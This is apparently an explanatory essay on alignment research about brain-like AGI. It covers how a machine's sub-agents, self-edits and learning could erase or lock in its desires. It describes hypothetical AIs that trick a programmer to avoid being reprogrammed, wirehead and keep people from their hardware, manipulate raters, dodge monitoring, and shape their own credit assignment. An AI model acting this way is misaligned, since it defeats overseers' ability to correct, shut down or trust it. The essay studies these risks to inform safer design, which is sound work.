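The result also depends on having one evaluator that cares about both goals. Suppose instead that the machine contains two sub-agents, one that cares only about solar cells and one that cares only about the garden. The facts about effort are the same as before, but the options look different depending on who is judging:

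| Who judges | Keep both | Delete the garden | Delete the solar cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator with both desires | 3.58 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| The solar-cell part | 1.79 | 2.40 | 0 |
| The garden part | 1.79 | 0 | 2.40 |

Whichever part gains control will delete the other, even if nothing is wasted. The risk of being deleted first gives each part another reason to hurry. If a coin toss decides which part gets control first, each can expect half of 2.40, or 1.20. Both would do better under a truce that guaranteed each of them 1.79.

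It matters whether true sub-agents can form in a system with one critic, because a hostile sub-agent would have a lasting reason to erase one of the system's desires. A single evaluator that temporarily forgot that desire could make the same edit, but it would have no lasting reason to do so.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, describes a less violent contest in *Coalitional agency*. In his account, an agent's goals try to preserve themselves and bargain with one another, and the agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic. A simple sub-agent can keep a good deal of influence that it locked in before others became far more intelligent. On this view, the garden part might survive by making a binding agreement while it was still strong.

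### Committees with vetoes

One simple form of truce gives every part a veto. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) works out what a system with this rule would prefer. He points out a gap in the argument, often made by theorists, that a system must either maximise a single *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome, or throw away resources. For example, someone who likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on pizza might always accept an extra topping but refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

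A person may refuse to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one and also refuse the reverse swap. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would be willing to swap either way. Nor does one pizza have a higher utility for them, because then they would accept one of the swaps. Yet nobody can make money from them through a series of trades that ends where it began. A committee of two would behave the same way if one member cared only about pepperoni, the other cared only about mushrooms, and any change needed the consent of both.

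Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no circles. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

The same method covers preferences that depend on history. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. To describe this person consistently, we have to treat New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia as different states. Markets are the main real-world example of such preferences. Whether a market as a whole accepts a trade depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and the traders never vote to redistribute it, so in general no single utility function describes the market.

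If a machine worked like this, the garden part would veto any proposal to delete the desire for the garden. Even a weak part would have this protection, which would not depend on diminishing returns. But the garden part would also veto a plan that gave up one rose bush for a thousand solar cells.

That suggests a way to distinguish such a committee from a single evaluator that tends to stick with what it is doing. The hungry and thirsty mice usually repeated their last choice, which looks a little like the pizza example. If a bonus for the current goal causes this, a mouse that is eating will switch to water if offered enough of it, whereas under a veto it would keep eating however much water was offered.

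Wentworth suggests that people's choices approximate those of a committee, since they also seem to depend on history. He would bet that a complete brain scan would reveal several negotiating optimisers rather than one. That bet goes well beyond the theorem, which shows only that a committee could have made the same choices. In Byrnes's design, a change in what the machine is thinking about could also make its choices depend on its history, even with only one optimiser.

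### Contracts that close the gaps

Vetoes can be expensive. Suppose the machine will receive one of two offers tomorrow, with equal probability. Offer A gives the solar-cell part 3 points and costs the garden part 1. Offer B does the reverse. With vetoes, the machine will refuse either offer and gain nothing. If the parts agree today to accept whichever offer arrives, each can expect

$$0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$$

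so both should sign. From then on, the machine acts as if it were maximising the sum of the two parts' points.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell used this kind of reasoning against Wentworth's earlier view. They argued that the members of a committee have an incentive to make contracts that fill in the missing preferences, so a system that starts out as a committee tends to become more like a single agent. A machine that can edit itself could enforce such a contract by building it into its values.

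Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes part of this. He says Wentworth and Lorell hold that agents with gaps in their preferences choose *dominated* plans, which are worse than some available alternative by the agent's own standards. Petersen proves that such agents can avoid this by following a suitable rule. For example, a mule might prefer fresh hay to stale hay but be unable to compare either with a bucket of water. If it considers each swap separately, it might trade its fresh hay for water and then the water for stale hay. Under Petersen's rule, it compares whole plans and rejects any that is worse than another. The mule may still take the water, but it won't then trade it for stale hay, because it could have kept the fresh hay.

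The same rule gets the machine out of its difficulty with the two offers. These are its four plans, with the expected change for each part:

| Plan | Solar-cell part | Garden part |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |
| Accept only offer A | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only offer B | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The rule forbids refusing both offers, because accepting either offer is better for both parts. It does not rank accepting either offer above or below either of the last two plans, so the machine may choose any of these three. By planning, the machine has recovered the lost gains without a contract between the parts.

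Petersen and Wentworth disagree about whether choosing a plan completes the agent's preferences. Petersen says that a mule that sets off at random towards the water has not acquired a preference for water, even though we can now predict where it will end up. He also proves that some gaps in the agent's preferences always survive when options appear that it had never thought of. Wentworth replied in the comments that the rule just moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

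Their argument was about the AI shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving an AI a gap between outcomes in which people shut it down and outcomes in which they don't, so that it won't resist shutdown. For predicting self-editing, Wentworth's objection seems more important. If no other plan beats "delete the garden and build solar cells", the machine may pick that plan, and after that the gap gives the garden no protection.

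### What a merged system would want

Suppose the two parts do merge. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi describes the result. It assumes that each member ranks gambles by their expected utility, that the group does so too, and that the group respects any preference all its members share. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2$$

With equal weights, the solar-cell part and the garden part would together have the value function $\ln(1+10x) + \ln(1+10y)$. This is the value function of the machine that scored an even split at 3.58 and had no reason to delete anything. So two parts that would have erased each other can merge into a single agent that keeps both desires.

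The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. With weights of 2 and 1, the merged machine would spend 70 per cent of its effort on solar cells. With weights of 1 and 0, it would spend all its effort on them, and the other goal would have no influence.

The parts' chances of winning a fight narrow the range of splits that both should accept. If the chances are even, each part can expect 1.20 from fighting, so neither should accept less than about 23 per cent of the effort, the share that yields 1.20. If the solar-cell part has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will insist on at least 77 per cent, and the garden part should accept as little as 3 per cent. A part that would probably lose a fight may therefore survive a merger, but with so little weight that the merged machine would later delete it to avoid a small inconvenience.

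Parts are harder to merge when each values its share of the effort linearly, without diminishing returns. The weighted sum is then highest when the part with the larger weight gets everything. If the weights are equal, the sum is the same however the merged machine divides its time. The parts could toss a coin to decide which one gets the whole year, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

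Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, set a higher standard for a merger and ask when it can be met: every part must be better off in the group than it would be with complete control. In their model, an agent is a list of probabilities for the outcomes it tends to bring about, and the logarithm of each probability measures how much the agent likes that outcome. To get the group's probability for an outcome, they raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale so that the group's probabilities add up to 1. Apart from the rescaling, this is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to the logarithms of the members' probabilities.

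They prove that with only two possible outcomes, two different agents can never both gain, but with three or more they sometimes can. Suppose two agents give the same outcome a probability of 0.90. The first gives the other two outcomes 0.09 and 0.01, and the second reverses these. With equal weights, the group's probabilities are about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. Each agent's expected score rises from −0.358 to −0.318 because the group gives more probability to the outcome they both favour and less to the other two.

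Lee and colleagues show that if the group instead takes a simple average of the probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, it can never make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The solar-cell and garden parts couldn't meet Lee and colleagues' standard under either method, since each would score 2.40 with full control and only 1.79 after an equal merger. They would merge to avoid a fight rather than because they wanted similar things.

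### Parts with different beliefs

Fixed weights also require the parts to agree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows this with two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other believes but does not change their own belief.

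If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. But suppose they tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each now expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights could carry it out. Whatever colour it sees, such a robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below a third, gives Alice everything if her weight is above two thirds, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between.

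Critch proves that a policy which can't be improved for one party without harming the other must do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must shift its priorities towards whoever predicted the observations better. After an observation $o$, the new weights are in the ratio

$$w_A\,P_A(o) : w_B\,P_B(o)$$

where $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to that observation. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything then scores 27, compared with 20 for cutting the cake in half, so the robot gives it to her. If Alice and Bob had shared the same beliefs, the weights would never have changed, and Harsanyi's formula would have been enough.

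Critch adds that if a human mind works roughly like this, a shift in its priorities might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. He leaves several practical problems open. Parties may lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do without a deal. They may also have evidence that the others lack, in which case they should exchange information before betting.

In Byrnes's design, the drives share one Thought Generator and therefore one model of the world. Since they don't have separate beliefs, fixed weights would be enough to combine them. But a rival sub-agent would probably need memories that the rest of the machine couldn't access, and parts with separate memories could easily form different expectations.

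A merger between such parts could lead to the erasure that each had hoped to avoid. Suppose the solar-cell part and the garden part merge with equal weights but disagree about the weather as sharply as Alice and Bob disagree about the cake. After one observation that favours the solar-cell part, the garden gets only 2 per cent of the machine's effort. After two, the garden part's relative weight is 1 in 81, and the garden gets nothing. The machine would then have almost no reason to keep the garden part's desire. The garden part would have agreed to this in advance because it expected to win the bet.

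## Which parts of itself would it protect, and which would it change?

Deleting the desire for a garden would change only what the machine has learned to value. A machine with access to its own code could also change the fixed rules that issue its rewards, or the learning process that turns rewards into values. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has some values. These affect how willing it is to adopt new ones and how likely it is to tamper with the learning process.

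### Three things it could edit

A simple version of the critic's learning rule contains all three targets. If $w$ is the value the critic has learned for a concept, and $r$ is the reward that arrives while the concept is active, then

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - w)$$

The reward function supplies $r$, the value function stores $w$, and the learning process moves $w$ towards $r$ at the rate $\alpha$.

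Suppose a machine has learned to value each new solar-cell design at 5. Its rewards depend on the ratings of a supervisor who has become hard to impress, so a design now brings a reward of only 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of a design will fall to 4.2 after the next one, then to 3.56, and eventually to about 1. A machine that understands how it learns can predict that it will lose interest and turn to other things. But when it makes this prediction, it still values designs at 5, so a future with few designs looks bad to it.

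It could prevent this by locking $w$ at 5, by rewriting the reward function so that each design brings 5, or by setting $\alpha$ to zero. All three edits preserve the desire, so the machine would choose among them by their side effects. Setting $\alpha$ to zero everywhere would also stop it from learning useful habits, so it would probably prefer to protect only $w$.

The machine therefore has a reason to protect its current desires and to stop any learning that would weaken them. It has no reason to protect its reward function as such. It would resist an engineer whose changes to the rewards would train its desires away, but it would change the rewards itself if that helped to keep those desires.

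### Why present values decide

Byrnes considers a system that thinks, "I am going to surgically alter my own Steering Subsystem." That subsystem makes the final judgment on every thought, yet it can approve a plan to replace its own circuits, because those circuits can't interpret the plan. Unless the scorecard predicts pain or something else the circuits have a rule for, they use the learned valence guess.

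The critic's guess depends on what it has learned so far, which may have little to do with the reward that the edit would bring. This is also why Byrnes is indifferent to cocaine despite all he has read about it. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, he imagines a supervillain threatening to blow up the moon. Someone who loved the moon would not respond by editing their own brain to believe that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. The edit would make them feel that the moon was safe, but they have to judge the plan beforehand, when they still care about the real moon. A commenter on this example said that people fail at this all the time. People do deceive themselves, but they seldom plan to.

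The machine might well remove its innate curiosity drive. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that a system that already knows a lot will seek out new information because this helps it invent solar cells, even if novelty no longer brings any innate reward. By then, the innate drive may mostly distract the machine with irrelevant puzzles. If the machine values solar cells and doesn't value curiosity for its own sake, deleting the drive looks like an improvement. People do something similar when they take an appetite suppressant to help them stick to a diet.

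A single evaluator can therefore approve removing the innate drives it learned from, once its values no longer depend on them.

### Which agents keep their goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied idealised agents that can rewrite their own goals at any time. They found that two things determine whether an agent keeps its goals: which utility function it uses to judge the future, and whether it predicts that its edited self will behave differently. They compared three types:

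- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it edits.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, and it predicts that its edited self will act on the edited goals.

Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. To add some numbers, suppose the program expects an average utility of 0.5 per move if it doesn't make the edit. After the edit, it would no longer try to win, and its moves would average 0.1 when scored by the original function. With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady utility of $u$ per move adds up to $u/(1-0.9) = 10u$.

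| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent might ruin itself by accident, because it sees no difference between the two options. Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that any edits it makes leave its actions just as good by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent will not change its utility function, but that proof assumes the agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains, which the later proof does not need to assume.

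Neither type of foresight would stop the chess program from tampering with the board software so that it appeared to win. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to the information the function receives.

A brain-like AGI with a good understanding of itself would be most like the realistic agent. Its learned value function plays the role of the utility function, so the theorem suggests that it will protect what it has learned to want rather than the rewards its engineers wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because the theorem assumes that goals stay fixed unless the agent edits them, whereas ordinary learning keeps changing the value function. Everitt and colleagues also say that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also want to stop exploring, since trying things at random usually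 lowers the utility it expects.

Abram Demski makes a similar distinction in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), where he pictures the utility function as a box that outputs a score. An agent that aims to make the box output high scores has good reason to take control of it. An *observation-utility agent* instead predicts what each plan would lead to, scores the predictions with the box as it is now, and chooses the plan with the best score, so it has no special reason to tamper with the box. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI is closer to this second kind of agent, with the Thought Assessors and the Steering Subsystem together serving as the box. But credit assignment gradually rewrites part of this box, so the AGI has changes to defend against even if nobody else tries to tamper with it.

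### Seizing the reward signal

*Wireheading* means taking control of one's own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to send a current through a wire into their brains. Some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. A machine could do the equivalent by writing an enormous number into the part of its memory that holds the reward.

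Byrnes distinguishes between a *weak* wireheading drive, which is a desire for more reward all else being equal, and a *strong* one, which overrides every other desire. In people, he very roughly equates wireheading with wanting to feel good. Almost everyone wants that, but almost everyone also cares about other things, so he thinks people usually have the weak drive but not the strong one.

A machine will want reward only if it has a concept of its own reward and credit assignment gives that concept a positive value. Blocking makes this harder, because older concepts such as "a finished design" already get the credit for most rewards. But rewards are sometimes higher than expected, for many different reasons, and a high reward signal is the one thing these occasions all have in common. The concept is therefore likely to gain some value eventually, so Byrnes thinks a weak drive for reward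 will be tricky to prevent. A strong drive should be easy to avoid, since the machine only has to value something else as well.

Wireheading also creates a dilemma for designers. Suppose a finished design brings a reward of 5, and hacking the reward signal would bring a million. A critic that predicted rewards perfectly would value the hack at a million, and the machine would carry it out. The machine would prefer the design if the critic valued the hack at 0, but that value would be badly wrong. Byrnes calls such a mismatch between learned values and actual rewards *inner misalignment*, and designers normally want to avoid it. But if training keeps making the critic more accurate, the critic will eventually favour wireheading.

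In *The technical alignment problem*, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes responds that designers should stop treating accuracy as the aim. He judges an update to the critic by whether it brings the machine's values closer to what the designers intended. An update that takes them further away is bad, even if it improves the critic's predictions. Designers would still need a way to block such an update, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have one.

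The machine's existing values might keep it from trying the hack. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single experience of the hack would raise the hack's value from 0 to 200,000, and a desire for solar cells worth 5 would then hardly matter. A machine that foresaw this would have a strong reason never to try the hack. Byrnes similarly avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*. It protects the machine only if the machine understands the danger before its first experience of the hack, which could happen by accident.

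A machine that wanted to wirehead could still be dangerous. It would realise that people were likely to shut it down and repair the fault. To wirehead for a long time, it would therefore have to keep people away from its hardware and secure a supply of electricity, and perhaps build a second AI to guard it.

### Desires it would not protect

The machine would not defend every desire it has. Byrnes asks whether an AGI that is supposed to obey the law values obeying it, and whether it values having that value. A machine with Approval Reward could value obeying the law without valuing that it does, which would give it a motive to get rid of its respect for the law. If an AGI doesn't value obeying the law but wants to, it has a motive to acquire that respect, and its designers should be glad to let it.

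Secure software might not prevent either change, because the machine could influence credit assignment by controlling its own thoughts. If "obeying the law" has a value of 2 and a lawful act is about to bring a reward of 4, a learning rate of 0.25 would raise the value to 2.5. A machine that wants to lose its desire to obey the law could turn its attention to "my clever design" just before the update, so that the credit goes there instead. It could also think about the law whenever something unpleasant happens. An event with a reward of −2 would then lower the value from 2 to 1. Byrnes thinks people who hate something and want to like it can sometimes succeed in a similar way.

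The machine might also edit out desires that concern only the present moment. One of Byrnes's readers imagined walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. Disliking the smell is no reason to refuse a mask that blocks it. Similarly, a machine that merely finds lying unpleasant has no obvious reason to keep finding it unpleasant. If it wanted its future self to be honest, it would reject an edit that removed the unpleasantness, because the edit would lead it to lie.

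Byrnes's additive critic might offer a little protection here, because the thought "I will stop minding my own lies" includes the concept of lying. If lying has a value of −4 and is 0.3 active in this thought, it subtracts 1.2. But if the edit would also produce more solar cells, worth 2, the total is still positive, at 0.8. And if the machine thinks of the edit as "an update to module 12", the penalty disappears because the thought no longer includes lying.

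*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a related worry that if a machine has both desires about outcomes and motives such as honesty and helpfulness, the desires will eventually suppress the motives. A desire for an outcome gives the machine a reason to remove whatever gets in the way, including those motives, but a motive that only affects how it acts now may give it no reason to protect that motive for later.

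A machine might even give up a desire about the future if others could see its goals. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. If a machine's desire for solar cells made everyone afraid to trade with it, weakening that desire might get more solar cells built, so the machine could favor the change while still judging it by its present desires.

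Approval Reward could make a machine more open to change. If the people it wants to impress admire those who grow and change their minds, changing looks attractive to it. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Approval Reward doesn't push people to keep their current desires.

### When should it accept correction?

Byrnes describes how an AGI could come to resist correction through its ordinary cycle of thought, without an innate drive for self-preservation. In his example, an AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open a laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it and predicts that it would then stop working on a cure. That thought gets a negative valence, so the Thought Generator replaces it with the idea of tricking the programmer into leaving the AGI alone. This idea gets a positive valence, so the AGI keeps it and begins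 to work out the details.

Explaining the mistake to the machine may not help. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander in which aliens say that they created humanity and made an error, because people were supposed to eat their children. Even if the aliens could prove this, nobody would accept the corrective gene. People would understand what their makers had intended without wanting it for themselves.

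Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show in a simple grid world how much depends on what an agent takes into account. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly pays for rocks. The mistake gets corrected if the agent passes the user. It can also walk onto special tiles that change what its reward function pays for. Four agents behave as follows:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
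|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes its reward function to pay for both, then collects both |
| It uses its current reward function and foresees the effects of a correction | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its current reward function and ignores the effects of a correction | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| It treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

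The third agent accepts correction because it plans on the false assumption that its present reward function will control all its later actions. It therefore sees nothing to gain by avoiding the user. The hunger and thirst critics at the crossroads made the same kind of assumption, which left their machine waiting for ever, but here the assumption is useful. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore changes to their reward function, while some versions of Sarsa may produce agents that foresee them. It would be hard to keep a brain-like AGI that understood itself from realising that its reward function could change.

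The fourth agent can foresee a correction and still welcome it, because it regards the correction as evidence about what it should want. But the agent might interrogate the user by force to learn more, or wrongly decide that a correction is uninformative and ignore it. Byrnes's critic, by contrast, stores a value for solar cells with no built-in doubt about whether it ought to have that value.

A brain-like AGI also has to start with random values, and its designers can give it the right ones only through learning. Byrnes therefore thinks its safety would depend on a "terrifying handoff". Early in training, the machine has the wrong values but is too incompetent to interfere with its own learning. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it must want people to be able to correct it. The alternative would be to make interference impossible even for a very capable machine, which he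 doesn't consider realistic.

The danger is that the machine could become able to block correction before it wants to accept it. Having a single set of values could make this worse, because there may be no part of the machine with a reason to side with the programmers, as there might be in a coalition. The original drives would not help either, because the fixed circuits could not recognise what the machine was doing.

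### Stopping the updates too early or too late

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says designers face a choice between two dangers. *Over-sculpting* means updating a machine's desires until they fit the reward function too well, loopholes included. For example, if human feedback is part of the reward, the machine might kidnap raters' families to force good ratings. *Under-sculpting* means stopping the updates too soon, so that the desires never become what the designers intended.

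The machine could cause under-sculpting itself by avoiding experiences that would change it, lowering its own learning rates, or building a successor with different learning code. It might also give itself a button to pause, inspect and reverse changes to its desires before they take effect. Byrnes compares it to a man who has spent years leading a successful campaign for nuclear disarmament. The man refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the campaign would suffer.

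Which desires a machine locks in depends on when it becomes able to do so. Suppose it learns to value solar cells in its first year and human safety in its second. If it takes control of its learning after one year, it will keep the desire for solar cells and never acquire the desire for human safety. A machine that learned the same two values in the opposite order could end up protecting only its desire for human safety. Both machines would have the same reward function and be perfectly unified. Byrnes calls this path-dependence and considers it the lesser problem with under-sculpting.

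He worries more about what happens when a machine meets situations that its concepts don't fit. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as the machine learns. When people face a strange new case, they think about it and see how they feel, repeatedly consulting their innate social drives. A machine without such drives would have nothing comparable to consult, so it might form a preference more or less at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that start with no value.

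The last possibility gives even a selfish machine a reason not to freeze its learning completely. If it values solar cells at 5 and then invents a better device that it classifies as something new, the device starts at 0. With $\alpha$ at zero, no reward could raise that value. Reasoning about what the device is for might sometimes make up for this, but a far-sighted machine would probably prefer controlling its learning to ending it.

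Byrnes thinks the urge to prevent changes in one's desires is a very strong default but not inevitable. His evidence is that people often welcome such changes and call themselves older and wiser. A reader replied that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, so they may be a poor guide to a mind far more capable than any human. Byrnes also mentions the cynical explanation that people can't prevent the changes and are making the best of it. Since nobody has been able to edit their own desires at will, the human evidence can't show how a machine with that power would behave.

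Another reader doubted that machines would handle new moral cases so badly, since Anthropic's Claude models already reason about unusual ones in detail. The reader added that much human morality comes from culture and argument, and that innate instincts did little to stop people from accepting slavery. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine at this, but he attributed it mainly to their training on human writing. He expects brain-like AGI to learn without imitating people in that way, so he thinks it would not inherit the same judgement.

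A third objection was that designers should rely less on a perfect reward function and more on a good upbringing, with people talking to and teaching the machine before it becomes superintelligent. Byrnes accepts that the training environment matters, but he thinks no environment can make up for a bad enough reward function. He also expects the machine to keep learning after it enters the real world, where its designers control very little of what it experiences.

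Some safety methods would work only if the machine did not stop its rewards from changing its learned desires. According to a comment on *Reward function design: a starter pack*, one way to give AIs goals that let people shut them down requires the AI to optimise for its reward. A machine that had locked in its love of solar cells would not meet that condition.

As one reader pointed out, a machine can be under-sculpted and over-sculpted at once, so there may be no safe amount of learning in between, even though the terms may suggest one. The machine might have learned to manipulate its supervisor's ratings through too much updating, and also have locked in a crude idea of safety that fails in the first situation its training didn't cover. Stopping the updates would preserve the manipulation, and continuing them would strengthen it.

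## What could designers see and adjust?

Designers could judge a machine's updates better if they knew why it valued each plan, but a critic that stores only a total, such as 3 for a party, doesn't record the reasons. In 2021 Byrnes suggested keeping a separate learned value estimate for each drive and adding the estimates whenever the machine needs a total. By August of that year he had come to think the brain does more or less the same thing.

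### Reading which drive is at work

Suppose an AGI has three drives: curiosity, doing what its supervisor wants, and following human norms. It is choosing between two plans. Plan P is a new trick for organising its own thoughts, which the supervisor doesn't understand at all. Plan Q is to fix some code. With every drive weighted equally, the estimates are as follows:

| | Curiosity | Supervisor's wishes | Norms | Total |
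|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 6 | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Plan Q | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| P's advantage over Q | +5 | −2 | −2 | +1 |

With a single critic, the supervisor would see only that P scores 6 and Q scores 5. With the separate estimates, she can see that the machine prefers P entirely out of curiosity, and that P is worse by the other two standards. Researchers already explain simpler agents this way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes charts that show how much of each type of reward an agent expects to gain or lose by taking one action instead of another.

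Keeping the estimates separate doesn't by itself change what the machine chooses, because their sum is what a single critic would have learned. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) uses the same fact to value a sequence of goals one goal at a time.

The method should also work when a plan is many steps away from any reward. A thinking strategy might be valuable because it helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with debugging code, which pleases the supervisor. Learning passes each drive's value back along this chain separately, so designers should still be able to see from the strategy's score that its value comes from pleasing the supervisor.

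Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability", meaning a poor substitute for understanding what a learned system is doing. It covers only the questions that designers chose in advance. If P were part of a plot to sabotage the supervisor's monitoring tools, the −1 for norms might hint at the plot but wouldn't reveal it.

Byrnes guesses that twenty value estimates would take only a few per cent more computing than one, since they could share most of a network. He also suggests adding assessors purely for monitoring, perhaps one for each of 30,000 words in the dictionary, so that programmers could see, for example, whether a plan involved dogs. These assessors would not affect the verdict, so the machine would get no reward for thoughts that made their outputs look good.

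The reward function would probably be easy to split up, because people would write its code. For existing agents, *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return several named components instead of one number. The designers of a brain-like AGI would still have to train an accurate forecast of each component, which is probably harder.

### Changing the weights while the machine runs

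Suppose the supervisor decides that curiosity has too much influence and cuts its weight from 1 to 0.25. The next time the machine compares the plans, their scores are

$$P: 0.25 \times 6 + 1 - 1 = 1.5 \qquad\qquad Q: 0.25 \times 1 + 3 + 1 = 4.25$$

so it chooses Q, without needing any new experience.

A machine with a single critic would still score the plans at 6 and 5 and would have to learn the new totals from new rewards. With a learning rate of 0.2, carrying out P once more lowers its score to 5.1, and a second attempt lowers it to 4.38, at which point the machine prefers Q. Those two attempts could be disastrous if the supervisor changed the weight because P was dangerous. Long plans take longer to correct because a textbook critic passes value back only one step per attempt.

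Byrnes illustrates this delay with an alien who removes a person's drive to be admired. The person tells a joke, everyone laughs, and the person feels nothing. After a few such experiences, they stop telling jokes. But they may keep watching football for months, because they don't realise they became a fan to fit in with their friends. If their brain kept a separate estimate for admiration and the alien set that estimate's weight to zero, the thought of watching football would immediately lose that part of its appeal.

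One reader objected that a machine with a model of the world wouldn't need this feature, because it could predict that admiration would no longer bring any reward. That would work if the machine applied the new reward function to the futures it imagined. But in Byrnes's design, learned assessors evaluate those futures, and they don't automatically change when the machine learns a new fact.

Byrnes compares adjustable weights to a car's steering wheel, which has to turn the wheels immediately. But his proposal changes only how the machine evaluates thoughts, not the habits that determine which thoughts come up. A person adjusted this way might still start telling a joke without thinking. Byrnes considers this acceptable because an AGI is most dangerous when it invents new plans, and it would almost certainly have to evaluate those. He expects that a system that learned separate habits for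 each drive would need several times the resources.

*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) describes a possible middle course, in which the critic and the actor each combine their own components using the same set of weights, so changing the weights changes both values and actions. But the system learns those components, so they may not match drives that a designer could name.

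### When the estimates are wrong

Even accurate estimates can go out of date when the weights change, because they predict what will happen if the machine keeps behaving as before. Suppose a trip to the library used to bring 5 for curiosity and 1 for the supervisor's wishes, because the machine always wandered off to browse. With the new weight of 0.25 on curiosity, the trip scores 2.25. But a less curious machine would do the research it was sent to do, and might earn 1 for curiosity and 4 for the supervisor's wishes, for a weighted total of 4.25. Until it learns this, it will wrongly prefer another plan that scores 3.

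Plans unlike anything in the machine's experience are a more serious problem. *The technical alignment problem* points out that many different value functions can fit the same history of rewards. If a machine has lost reward every time people caught it lying, "lying is bad" and "getting caught is bad" fit equally well. An estimate that designers have labelled "honesty" might then give a high score to a lie that nobody will discover. Byrnes argues that a value function is most likely to be wrong about new ideas, since it can only compare pieces of them with old thoughts. The method is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar plans, which are the ones people most need help to understand.

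An estimate's meaning can also change while its label stays the same. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years. Then it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has some kind of mind (panpsychism), and stops valuing people more than rocks.

Designers could watch for signs of trouble, such as assessors becoming very uncertain or disagreeing in unusual ways. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting such cases but has no good answer for what to do next. The machine could reject every plan that set off the alarm, but if that happened too often, it would never do anything. He expects programmers would then make the alarm less sensitive until the machine became useful again, and it's unclear whether the alarm would still give enough protection.

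### Adjusting language models and robots

The closest working example of adjustable weights comes from language models. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) trained a separate value function for each objective, such as helpfulness or safety. The language model stays fixed and generates several options for the next block of text. The value functions score each option, and the system adds the one with the highest weighted sum of scores to its answer. Such methods let engineers change the weights without retraining the model.

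Son and colleagues' own method automatically sets the weights to help whichever objective is doing worst. Suppose one block scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 5 and 4. With equal weights, the system would choose the first. At a strong setting, their method would put almost all the weight on safety and choose the second. In tests with up to ten objectives, it scored higher on the lowest-scoring objective than competing methods.

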